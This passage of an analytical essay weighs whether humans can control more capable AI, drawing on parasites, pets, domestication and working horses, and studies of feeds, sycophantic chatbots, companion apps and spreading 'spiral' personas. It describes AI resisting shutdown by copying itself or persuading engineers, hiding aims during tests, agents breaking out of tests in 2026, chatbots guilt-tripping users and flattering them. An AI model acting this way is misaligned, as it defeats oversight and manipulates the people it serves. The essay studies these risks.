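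Cats also became easier and cheaper to keep. One reply noted that cat litter went on sale only after the Second World War, and that neutering and cheap meat had removed other drawbacks. These changes may explain the better care of cats as much as moral progress does. The post has little evidence to separate the two explanations, since people in rich countries grew wealthier over the same period that they started treating their cats better.

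### The five questions

The table applies the five-question test to pets and owners in both directions.

| Question | Pet steering its owner | Owner steering the pet |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a target? | Yes, such as food, attention or an open door | Yes, such as company, good behaviour or a certain appearance |
| How wide is the range? | Parts of the owner's day, spending and travel | Nearly everything, including breeding, diet, movement and death |
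| Is there correction? | Yes, by persisting or trying something else | Yes, by training, confinement and medical treatment |
| Does it hold against resistance? | Only weakly | Mostly, though cats are hard to train |
| Can the steered party end it? | Yes, by giving the animal up | Rarely, though some cats move in with a neighbour |

Pets are better than most of the parasites at correcting a failed attempt. A reader of Why Evolution Is True described a cat that sits silently by its empty dish until someone fills it. If nobody does, it goes to its owner and claws at her arm. The cat has a target, notices that the dish is still empty and changes its method. When this works, the cat controls whether its owner fills the dish, which is a counterexample to the claim that nothing controls a far more intelligent being.

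A pet's control over its owner is narrow and depends on the owner's tolerance. A cat's owner can shut the bedroom door, buy an automatic feeder, or have the cat neutered even if it resists. Dogs and cats get people to care for them, but people decide what that care includes and which animals receive it.

Hinton's example of a mother and baby involves the same response to crying, but the baby is in a stronger position than a cat. It carries half its mother's genes, so selection maintains her response to it, and within a few years it can argue with her, which a cat never can. Other people set the firmest limits on what owners may do. In England and Wales, for example, the Animal Welfare Act 2006 requires owners to meet their animals' needs, and courts can ban offenders from keeping animals.

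## From these cases to human control of AI

A cat that claws its owner until she fills the dish controls a small part of the behavior of a far more intelligent animal. People who apply such cases to AI draw four conclusions: that Hinton's claim is false, that people have a better chance of controlling AI than he suggests, that people should copy what cats did, and that people can do without control if they and AI benefit each other. Each conclusion depends on further premises of its own, so some may hold even if others fail.

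### Whether the cases refute the claim

The simplest argument is a counterexample to Hinton's claim that less intelligent things do not control more intelligent ones. The claim is false if even one of these cases is an exception. The cat that gets its owner to fill its dish is one, and so is the guide dog that refuses a dangerous command.

The best objection is that these cases refute only the strictest version of Hinton's claim. He is worried about a machine that could do many things people would need to prevent, and none of the cases combines a wide gap in intelligence with control over a wide range of behaviour.

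A defender can reply that people may need to control only a few things about an AI, such as whether it keeps running and whether it can reach the internet, just as a thermostat controls only a house's temperature. But an AI, unlike a house, could look for ways around that control. If it aimed to keep running, it could copy itself to another computer, persuade an engineer to leave it on, or make itself so useful that a company would lose too much by switching it off. By Ashby's law, people would need a response to each such move, including those they had not thought of. Narrow control would be enough only if it blocked every route to serious harm.

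### Who did the steering

It is also unclear whether the parasites are cases of a less intelligent thing steering a more intelligent one, because natural selection, not the individual parasite, produced the method of control. If selection counts as a kind of intelligence, the fly was steered by something much better than a fly at solving such problems, and the case is no exception to Hinton's claim.

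People disagree about whether selection counts as an intelligence. The LessWrong post on cats describes evolutionary pressure as an intelligence that acts with intentionality but without sentience. A commenter replied that it is only a pressure, like air pressure, and cannot look ahead. For example, social living has evolved in spiders at least 20 times and keeps dying out, probably because of inbreeding, a problem a planner would have noticed by now. The author thought they were mostly disagreeing about a definition, as people do when they argue over whether language models think or merely predict the next word. The author also warned against assuming that evolution cannot achieve something just because it has no agency.

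*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, suggests that describing genes as scheming is useful mainly where nobody with intentions is doing the selecting. One could say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears and soft fur. This isn't strictly wrong, but it adds nothing, because breeders liked these traits and chose dogs that had them. By this standard, it makes sense to speak of a fungus's strategy, since nobody chose which spores would survive, but much less sense to speak of a pug's or modern wheat's. Cats are somewhere in between, because most have chosen their own mates.

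Whether or not natural selection is intelligent, it involved far more trials than any individual parasite could have run. Anyone who hopes people can repeat a parasite's success with AI therefore has to ask how many trials people will get and how much harm a failure would do.

Failures cost a fungal species very little. A mutant that cannot steer its fly leaves few offspring, and the rest of the species carries on. A failure with a very capable AI might be much more serious. Suppose that each attempt to find a reliable method of control has a probability p of succeeding and a probability q of causing a disaster that prevents any further attempts. Otherwise, people can try again. The probability that they succeed before a disaster is

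p / (p + q)

For the fungus, q is practically zero, so it can succeed eventually even if p is one in a billion. If p and q are both 1 in 100 for people, their chance of eventual success is 50 per cent. If they reduce q to 1 in 1,000, perhaps by testing weaker systems on isolated computers, their chance rises to 91 per cent.

People also have advantages over selection. They can work out why an attempt failed, which makes the next one more likely to succeed, and they can apply a good idea from one AI to an unrelated one. Training makes an enormous number of small automatic adjustments to an AI, so a company can get through a lot of trial and error in months.

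But the formula assumes that the problem stays the same. A cockroach's brain has probably changed little in the last million years, while AI companies release more capable systems every few months, so a method that controlled the last system may not control the next. People also can't practise controlling a machine that surpasses them in every respect until somebody has built one.

### Whether the cases improve the odds

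The cases can also support a more modest argument, as evidence rather than as a refutation. Less intelligent things have sometimes steered more intelligent ones, so people have a better chance of steering a more intelligent AI than if this had never happened. This reasoning is sound but limited, because how much better the chance is depends on what someone believed beforehand.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a strict law that nothing ever controls a more intelligent thing. If there is no such law, she gives people a 40 per cent chance of controlling AI, so her overall estimate is 20 per cent. When she learns that a cat can get its owner to fill its dish, she rejects the law and her estimate doubles to 40 per cent. Her brother also starts at 20 per cent, but his reason is that he expects AI to be fast, numerous and hard to understand. The cat should hardly change his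 estimate, since cats would get their dishes filled whether or not people could control AI. Hinton is more like the brother, because he already accepted that a baby can control its mother.

The main objection to this comparison is that people and AI are too different from the other pairs. Some of the differences favour people, who decide whether to build an AI and what it learns from. They can also test thousands of copies, go back to an earlier version after a mistake, and examine what happens inside the system. No parasite, crop or pet has had anything like this power over the animal or person it steers.

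Other differences make it harder for people to control AI. A fly cannot discover that a fungus is steering it, but people discovered how the Guinea worm used them and have nearly eradicated it. An AI more intelligent than people might notice what its training was meant to do and find a way to undo it, perhaps after reading what researchers had published about their methods. Developers can read every number in an AI's neural network, but they do not know what most of the numbers do, so being able to look inside it helps them only to a limited extent.

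Parasites can also persist despite failing with many of their hosts, as the fluke does with killifish, but people might have to succeed with every sufficiently powerful AI.

People's advantages over AI are greatest while it is still weak enough to study safely. In the personal draft *Comparing some lifeforms to analyze the role intelligence plays in collaborative survival*, Wiles (2024) recommends using this period to select AI systems that have people's interests at heart, much as people turned wolves into dogs. Wiles contrasts dogs with snakes, which have hardly ever partnered with humans, and suggests that a smaller gap in intelligence makes partnership easier. That explanation is doubtful, since people have kept honeybees and silkworms for thousands of years, but the advice to start early doesn't depend on it.

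The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that people could not control a superintelligent AI, also raises the problem of how long control would have to last. In an online discussion, one commenter paraphrased him as asking what would allow a less intelligent species to control a more intelligent one indefinitely, when this has never happened. Another replied that it could be possible if the more intelligent species were only slightly ahead and stayed that way, especially if the less intelligent one had more resources, speed or numbers. They added, however, that people were making little effort to limit or monitor AI. The first commenter answered that AI was unlikely to stop at slightly more intelligent, and could have the advantage in speed and numbers too. The argument that control is possible therefore applied to AI of roughly human ability, but not to superintelligence.

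Keeping control of an AI indefinitely would require a very low chance of failure each year. If that chance were 1 per cent, control would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. If it were 0.1 per cent, control would have a 90 per cent chance. Parasites offer little guidance here, because a species of parasite survives by infecting new hosts rather than by controlling the same one forever. People would not need to keep control forever either, if they used their time in control to build an AI that cared about them.

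### Copying what cats did

The LessWrong post proposes a way to get such an AI. Its first two premises are that people care about cats for the cats' own sake and that this care improves as people become more capable. Its third is that the same thing could happen to an AI. If so, people could study how it happened with cats and then produce an AI that cared about people.

The claims about cats are partly true, but the third premise is weaker. Cats benefited from a response to infants that people already had. A newly built AI has no children and no evolved tendency to look after anything, so it has no such response for an appealing face or cry to trigger. The author also admits that the only way to check whether a more intelligent being is devoted to a less intelligent one is to let it do as it likes and watch, which would be too late with a dangerous AI.

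A defender can answer that training could supply the missing response. One commenter said that language models already love cats, because they learned from an internet full of people who do. Another pointed out that the models produce sentences that would express affection in a person, which doesn't tell us how they would act. A third replied that plenty of software already turns a model's text into actions. Even so, an AI that writes warmly about cats might not protect one if that conflicted with another goal.

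If people can train an AI to care, they aren't copying cats at all, but doing something closer to what dog breeders do.

### AI as domesticated

Boudry and Friederich develop the comparison with breeding in reply to Hendrycks, who argued that competition among AI systems would favour selfish ones. They agree that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding meets them too, and has produced many meek and obedient animals, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. They think the crucial question is who controls reproduction. At the time they wrote, developers decided which AI systems to build, copy and release. GPT-4, for example, did not create GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models. The premise that developers control reproduction becomes weaker as companies let AI do more of the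 work of building its successors.

Competition between companies need not make their products dangerous. Boudry and Friederich note that flying became much safer while airlines were competing for passengers, because customers and regulators cared about safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's security failures, and expensive legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate. Engineers understand the main ways a nuclear reactor can fail, such as a loss of coolant, but nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose AI might cause harm.

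Domestication in this sense also doesn't guarantee safety. An army that selected AI systems for their ability to kill would fully control their reproduction, as people do when they breed dogs to be vicious. Selection can also bring traits nobody wanted. Irish farmers grew the Lumper potato because it gave high yields on poor soil, but it was very vulnerable to the blight that arrived in 1845 and led to the Great Famine.

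Boudry and Friederich compare today's AI developers with breeders who worked before anyone understood genetics and whose experiments sometimes produced poisonous crops. They argue that not understanding how a trait arises doesn't make selection blind. This is true, but breeders can't select against a trait they haven't noticed.

An AI might also hide a trait on purpose, which no potato or dog can do. If it understood how its makers were judging it, it could behave well in tests while keeping other aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so its deception doesn't explain how selection could have made it selfish. Selfishness could evolve gradually only if designers missed it or failed to correct it generation after generation, and Boudry and Friederich see no compelling reason to expect this.

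Their reply counters Hendrycks's argument about natural selection, but it is less reassuring about control. An AI could acquire a harmful aim through a mistake in training, and a single powerful system with such an aim might cause a catastrophe. Boudry and Friederich say they do not rule this out. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' computers, suggest that training does not yet reliably set an AI's aims or the limits on how it pursues them.

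Domesticated animals go feral when they escape human control and choose their own mates. An AI would do the equivalent if it copied itself without supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that blind competition among such systems could be very dangerous. They think an intelligent AI would be more likely to plan its own successors than to leave them to blind selection. Such planning would hardly help people keep control, since the AI would have replaced them as the breeder.

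In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry discusses a similar distinction drawn by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. In their "breeder" scenarios, people control which AI systems reproduce, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises without human control. The three warn that AI capable of evolving could become dangerous long before it reached human intelligence. Boudry thinks ecosystem scenarios are further off than they suggest. But the parasites support their point about intelligence, since a fungus with no intelligence can kill an ant.

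### What ants would ask for

Dog breeders know what they want from a dog. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer asks whether people would know what to ask of an AI as far above them in intelligence as they are above ants. He explores what ants would get if they could steer humans, through seven imaginary memoirs by humans who serve them. He assumes that people can get the AI to follow their wishes, and he says that real ants could never have done this with humans, so his thought experiment is not evidence that a less intelligent party can steer a more intelligent one.

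In the first memoir, the humans who build bridges for the ants know too little about disease to stop an epidemic. The humans in the second memoir have more freedom, which causes a different problem. They get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to ant colonies to have more to kill. The ants could not have predicted this and could not understand it even if the humans explained it.

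The other memoirs try different rules:

- Humans may study disease in their spare time, but they go on doing only the same kinds of work for the ants.
- Humans may only give the ants information, but they cannot explain infection to an ant.
- Humans may act only in ways that ants would recognise, so they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal drug.
- Humans must leave ant hills unchanged, and they colonise other planets in order to protect them.
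- Humans must do what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans do.

The last rule seems the most promising, but it requires a council of humans to guess the ants' wishes. The council decides that some ants would like to travel near the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want in such cases, because an ant that understood the choice would no longer be much like an ant.

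The ants therefore miss most of what humans could do for them if they ask only for things they understand, but if they ask for more, they can't tell whether the humans are helping. Parasites don't have this problem because each needs only a few fixed results. A hairworm needs its cricket to enter water, and it would gain nothing from any other plan the cricket came up with. People, however, want many things from AI, including discoveries they can't yet describe.

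Conitzer considers the reply that future AI may not be so far above people. It might understand each subject only about as well as a talented person could after a lifetime of study. If so, people could follow its explanations and help make decisions. He thinks this is unlikely, because humans appeared so recently that they have probably not come close to the limits of intelligence. He finds it more realistic that an AI could become dangerous by greatly surpassing people in some abilities, such as speed or engineering, while remaining worse at others. Control methods that would fail with a true superintelligence might still work on such an AI.

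### Whether mutual benefit is enough

Some people who doubt that humans can control AI hope that they won't need to. A forum essay on power-seeking AI argues for this with a story about bees. In 10,000 BC, the cleverest bees worry that humans will one day be powerful enough to wipe them out. The danger is real, but the bees exaggerate it because they have not considered pollination. Humans eventually learn how useful bees are and start to protect them. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

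1. A powerful species has reason to preserve a weaker one that is useful to it.
2. People would be useful to a powerful AI.
3. The AI would be intelligent enough to realise this.
4. It would therefore preserve people, even if they could not control it.

The essay supports the first premise with examples of species that cooperate despite the danger. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander near their young. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone and seem to catch rodents more easily near the monkeys.

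For the second premise, the paper imagines an AI that wants to collect a rare orchid. The AI might get people to find the plants instead of building robots to search the world. People might also train its robots or teach it about art and emotions. Humans and ants have never worked together this way, partly because nobody can explain a job to an ant, but an AI could talk to people.

The essay adds that an AI might avoid people, as swimmers avoid jellyfish, or ignore them, as people ignore plankton. It argues that outcomes like these are much more common in nature than extermination, but accepts that indifference can be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest species.

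But counting species is a poor way to judge people's chances, because humans compete little with plankton and far more with other large land mammals. According to Boudry and Friederich, humans and their livestock now make up more than 96 per cent of the total weight of mammals. AI would need electricity, land and materials that people also need.

Even bees are a mixed example. Beekeepers look after honeybees and move them from orchard to orchard. Bumblebees also pollinate crops, but the United States listed the rusty patched bumblebee as endangered in 2017. Being useful also doesn't guarantee a good life. According to the essay, an AI might in a sense "farm" people, but domestication has not been a catastrophe for Bengal cats. It has been much worse for most chickens.

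A more basic problem is that people could stop being useful to an AI. The essay argues that ability alone gives no reason to expect disaster, because greater ability would make it easier for an AI to cooperate with people as well as to destroy them. But it would also make people easier to replace.

This happened to working horses, which people fed and bred in return for pulling ploughs and carts. Greenspun (2008), in *Will smarter computers replace humans?*, quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who says the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution began, and had fallen below two million by 1924.

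The fall in the United States was even larger. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, and estimates how much of the pulling power on farms came from tractors. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) gives the number of animals for most years in the table, and Olmstead and Rhode give it for 1960.

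| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million | 11 per cent |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 40 per cent |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65 per cent |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88 per cent |
| 1960 | Under 3 million | 97 per cent |

Horses could plough as well in 1960 as in 1918, but they were expensive to keep. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a grown farm horse needed the crops from about three acres each year. American horses and mules, including those in cities and mines, ate the produce of about 93 million acres of cropland in 1915, but only five million in 1960. Farmers used the freed land mainly to grow food and fibre for people.

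Clark observed that there was always a wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed. Suppose a horse costs $60 a year to feed and does work worth $100. If a tractor can do the same work for $40, nobody will pay more than $40 for the horse's work. The horse then costs its owner at least $20 a year more than it earns.

Many of the horses that farmers no longer needed went to slaughter. Between 1948 and 1958, according to Csorba, federally inspected plants killed about four horses for animal food for every ten that disappeared from farms. Most of the meat became food for dogs and cats.

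People often say that there will always be useful work for humans, however good machines become. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* points out that someone could have said the same about horses a century ago. Demand for horses' work collapsed even though they were still strong, fast and intelligent.

*learning more from horse employment history* describes how, in 1966, the economist Wassily Leontief used the decline of horses as a warning about the future of workers. American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982, but it has mostly stayed far below that since. Unlike horses, workers who lost their jobs to machines could learn to do something else, and machines still needed people to design and run them. This is less reassuring if an AI could learn the new jobs too, and do them for less than it costs a person to live.

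People, unlike horses, also own property and make laws, so they could share in the wealth that AI produced even if nobody needed their work. But this would last only while the AI respected their property and laws, or while people could enforce them. Enforcing laws against a powerful AI would require control, which the argument was supposed to show people could do without.

The number of horses in America later recovered somewhat. A 1999 survey counted 5.3 million horses and related animals, nearly all kept for recreation. An AI might keep people for similar reasons after it stopped needing their work, but it would decide how many to keep and how they lived.

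## Simple AI systems that steer people

Most worries about losing control to AI concern machines more intelligent than people. But a fungus with no neurons can make a fly walk to its death, so a program might not need much intelligence to exploit people either. Jesse Stone made this point about the algorithms that choose people's news, with wheat as the example. The mathematician Eric Weinstein made it with the example of an orchid.

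### Weinstein's orchid

The mirror orchid's lowest petal looks like a female of the insect species that pollinates the orchid. A male picks up pollen when he tries to mate with the petal, then carries it to the next orchid he mistakes for a female. The orchid doesn't have to make nectar to attract him, and he gets nothing in return.

In a talk published by Big Think, Weinstein explained how a plant without a brain could produce such a convincing copy. Males visit the more convincing flowers more often, so those flowers leave more offspring, and over many generations the insects' choices improve the lure. A male that is good at spotting fakes may avoid a poor one, but this also favours the flowers that make better fakes.

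Machines rarely reproduce, but a running program can start new programs. Weinstein thought that if the copies vary, and people's responses decide which ones spread, a "dumb computer program" could develop better and better lures for people. He called this "artificial out-telligence" and could find nothing it needed that was missing. Digital currencies such as Bitcoin could provide the reward.

Weinstein saw no existential risk in this. He thought it might serve as a warning that led people to take more advanced AI seriously. An orchid also needs its pollinators, so a lure that wiped them out would drive the orchid extinct.

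### What the mechanism needs

For software to evolve like the orchid, its lures must vary, the successful ones must leave more copies, and human attention or approval must determine which ones succeed. Suppose an app has two versions of a notification, and 5 per cent of people tap the first while 6 per cent tap the second. Each day, the app sends the two versions in proportion to the taps they received the day before. If they start equally common, the second will outnumber the first by about 95 to one after 25 days (1.2 to the power 25). The program only has to count taps, so this can happen without anyone knowing why the second version gets more of them.

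The program that counts is much simpler than a person, but whatever writes the notifications may not be. Today's chatbots outperform most people on many tests, so they are weaker examples than the orchid of something simple steering something intelligent. They are still relevant if flattery can spread through them without anyone planning it.

### Feeds, flattery and companions

Social media feeds meet all three conditions, although people do much of the copying. Posts vary, users imitate the ones that did well, and a ranking program shows more of what earlier viewers clicked on or replied to. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking program chose for users with the latest posts from accounts those users followed. The ranked feed showed more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts the program chose,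 so their clicks were a poor guide to what they said they wanted.

Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) tested how the ranked feed on X (formerly Twitter) affects political opinions, using about 5,000 American users. For seven weeks in 2023, each person used either the ranked feed or a chronological one. Those who switched to the ranked feed used X more, and some of their political views became more conservative. Switching the ranking off had no comparable opposite effect, partly because people kept following accounts they had found through it. The experiment does not show that anyone designed the ranking to change users' politics. By the standard biologists use for parasites, the extra use looks more like manipulation, while the change in opinion may be a side effect.

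A sycophantic chatbot agrees with its users and praises them more than it should. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so if people like flattery, training will favour it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In two experiments with about 1,600 participants, sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. Yet participants rated those answers higher, trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again.

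The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. The experiments show that people can rate an answer more highly even though it makes their judgement worse. They measured what people said they would do, not how many quarrels were left unresolved.

OpenAI seems to have accidentally selected for flattery in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within a week because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in trials liked it. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post written partly with AI, adds that those users came back more often,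 but this account is secondhand.

AI companions are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes from users of six popular companion apps. More than a third of the chatbots' replies used tactics that could delay the user, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly through curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Some of these tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app. The study does not show whether companies trained their chatbots to do this or the chatbots learned it from human writing.

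People can use an AI system heavily without being harmed by it. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found that heavier users tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse.

### Parasites or partners

The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks call smartphones parasites in Open Forum's *The six-legged smart phone*. They think the relationship began as a mutualism, because phones helped people find their way and stay in touch. Some popular apps then came to serve their makers and advertisers better than their users, who lost sleep and time with other people. Brown says in ANU's *Smartphones* (2025) that the comparison applies "at least some of the time".

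Brown and Brooks also discuss cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites and dead skin off larger fish. A wrasse sometimes cheats by biting its client, and the client may chase it away or stop visiting. This policing keeps the relationship good for both fish, but only if the client can detect the bite and respond. Both are harder for phone users, who can't see how an app chooses what to show them and may need the same phone for banking. In ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, Brown says that phones are useful because they lack friction, and that companies can exploit this.

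In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) simulated a game between a user, a machine and the user's surroundings. The user can learn from the surroundings, which takes effort, or ask the machine, which is easier but less reliable. Hu-Bolz and Stovold worry that relying on the machine will make the surroundings harder to deal with, so the user will rely on the machine even more.

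Hu-Bolz and Stovold looked for parasitism using transfer entropy, which measures how much one thing's past helps to predict another's next state, beyond what can be predicted from the other's own past. At some settings, far more information flowed from the user to the machine than the other way, and they called this parasitic. But they got this result by making the machine's influence on the user very weak, so the machine may take information from the user but hardly steers them. They also haven't yet calibrated the model with real-world data, so they can't use it to answer the question in their title.

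*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) classifies pairs of people and AI systems by how complex the AI is, how much the two exchange, and how well the person can correct the exchange. It uses the term "humanbot" for a person who is closely tied to an AI but has little control over the exchange, perhaps because they are isolated and the chatbot always encourages them. An intelligent person can become a humanbot, because the problem is a lack of correction.

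Solé and colleagues also discuss memes, which are ideas or phrases that spread by copying. Until recently, memes could survive only in human minds and institutions, so they had to suit human interests to some extent. Language models can now copy and recombine them easily. Solé and colleagues outline equations for how memes might spread among people and models, but have not tested the equations.

### When selection would favour helpful AI

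*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulates how people and AI might shape each other over time under different amounts of governance. Both did well when governance was moderate. When it was weaker or stricter, one side could dominate, both could get stuck in an arrangement with little benefit, or development could suffer. These results come from the equations Chakraborty chose, not from data about users.

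In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) asked when selection would favour AI that helps people. In their model, an AI system leaves copies when people deploy it. A helpful copy spends some of its resources on a service to people, while a self-directed copy spends everything on making more copies. Helpful systems can make everyone richer and still lose to self-directed ones, which share in the wealth without contributing to it. Selection favours helpful systems only if they get a reward that self-directed ones do not.

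That reward can come after a failure that hits every copy of a system at once, such as a fault in their shared software. People then restore some of the copies and try to favour the helpful ones. If they give no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

where p is the chance of a failure in each round of training and deployment, and c is the share of its resources that a helpful copy gives up. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they choose. The last term, a, is the system's ability to restore itself, relative to people's ability to restore it. The formula applies when s is above one half, and a result below zero means that selection favours no helpful behaviour at all.

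Suppose that p is 0.1, c is 0.2 and the system cannot restore itself. If s is 0.9, selection favours a system that is helpful 39 per cent of the time. If s falls to 0.7, selection favours one that is never helpful. The same is true if s stays at 0.9 but the system is 35 per cent as able to restore itself as people are to restore it.

The sycophancy experiments suggest one reason why s might be low. Participants preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to repair a conflict, so many would probably have chosen it if asked which one to restore. Lo and Zhao give another reason. Checking which systems are helpful takes effort but benefits everyone, so each person is tempted to leave it to others.

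### A persona that spread

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (LessWrong, 2025) describes what may be the closest real case to Weinstein's prediction. Lopez found Reddit users whose chatbots, usually GPT-4o, had taken on similar personas. The number of cases rose sharply from April 2025. The personas wrote mystical texts about spirals and their own consciousness, which the users posted online. Some texts were "seeds", prompts meant to bring out such a persona in another chatbot. Others were "spores", which stored enough detail to recreate a particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer model, and about half worked.

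Seeds can vary as users and chatbots rewrite them, and the ones that appeal to people are more likely to reach new users. One commenter compared them to chain letters, which spread because they include instructions to copy them. Another said the process could become real evolution only if companies trained new models on the posts. Such training may be necessary for the chatbots to evolve this way, but the seeds could evolve without it.

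Lopez had recorded 115 cases by hand and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. Her cases were people who posted in public, and she had no comparison group. She called a persona parasitic only if it harmed its user, chiefly by reinforcing false beliefs. One commenter thought many users were being kind to what they took for a conscious being, and that parasites do not usually have willing hosts. Lopez replied that a parasite is still a parasite if its host consents. She is right by the biological definition, but that definition also requires harm to the host, and nobody has measured how often these users were worse off. After another commenter asked for data, she changed her claim that most cases were "clearly" parasitic to say that they seemed so to her.

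*Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI* extends the comparison to any system that uses people as vehicles, as the zombie-ant fungus uses ants, but this is also an analogy. *Persona Parasitology* is more useful because it considers what the parasite view predicts. For example, a parasite that needs an active host to spread should do better if it doesn't disable the host too soon. If personas are under similar selection, the versions that spread widely should leave their users well enough to keep posting. Researchers could check this by comparing how far different seeds spread with what happened to the people who used them.

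The personas became less common after OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. Many users grieved for the model and campaigned for its return, which led OpenAI to bring it back within days. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

### Who chooses, who benefits and who can stop

One objection is that companies decide what their products optimise. If a company designs an app to hold people's attention, the company is steering them and the app is its tool, much as engineers steer drivers with traffic lights. Brown and Brooks partly accept this. Downes quotes them as saying that a phone's activity reflects the goals of the companies behind it, "at least in part". The objection is strong for phones and most feeds. It is weaker for the GPT-4o update, which was more flattering than OpenAI had intended, and it barely applies to seeds, which no company designed.

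Users also benefit, often a great deal, which counts against calling the products parasites. But a useful product can still steer people, and benefits are hard to infer from use. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) found that students wanted payment to give up TikTok while other students kept it. Many would nonetheless have preferred that nobody had it, themselves included, so part of its apparent value came from not being left out.

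The same result complicates the objection that people can just stop. Many do, but someone who quits while their friends stay may lose touch with them. Brown and Brooks conclude that individual choice is not enough and that people need collective rules, such as Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

### The five questions

The table applies the five-question test to the four cases with the best evidence.

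| Case | Target | Range | Correction | Resistance | Can the user end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | Clicks and time, chosen by a company | What people see and, to some extent, their views | Yes, the ranking changes with each response | Weak if people leave, though some effects last | Yes, but leaving alone can be costly |
| Sycophantic chatbot | Approval, through training | How people judge themselves and others | Yes, during training | Little tested | Yes |
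| Companion app at a goodbye | Probably a longer conversation | How long people stay | Possible, with another message | Some people become annoyed and want to leave | Yes |
| Spiral persona | At most, the spread of its text | Beliefs and posting, sometimes for months | None shown | Some users stopped after an obvious lie | Usually |

The feed comes closer to Dennett's idea of control than the fungi do, because it measures what each person does and adjusts what it shows next. If someone loses interest in football, the feed can show them cookery instead. It controls only how much they use the app, and only partly, because it can't reach someone who has deleted it. The company also chooses the feed's target and can change it. A spiral persona can affect more of a person's life, but nobody has shown that anything responds when its user loses interest.

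### Why the examples are less reassuring

People who cite parasites against Hinton usually hope that humans could steer a more intelligent AI as a parasite steers its host. But people could also be in the host's position, since a ranking program is much simpler than its users and already affects how they spend their time. Keeping AI less intelligent than people would not prevent this kind of steering.

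People can also steer a chatbot while it steers them, and being steered may weaken their control. They shape chatbots by judging the answers, so if flattery affects their judgement, it also affects the process that is supposed to correct the chatbot. The orchid's pollinators are in a similar position, since their own choices improve the next deception. Unlike the insects, people can change what they reward. For example, they could rate advice a month later, once they knew how it had turned out, though this would be slower and more expensive than counting thumbs-up ratings.

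*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any AI seizing power. People now influence the economy, culture and government by voting, by choosing what to buy, and by doing work that these systems need. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that influence could gradually weaken. Programs that steer people's attention could add to the problem even if each had only a narrow effect.

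Lo and Zhao's model partly supports Weinstein's view that out-telligence is not an existential risk. If AI cannot restore itself, it has fewer people to restore it as the human population shrinks, so under the model's assumptions it cannot drive humanity to extinction. It could still persist for a long time while harming people, and this protection against extinction would disappear if AI could maintain itself.
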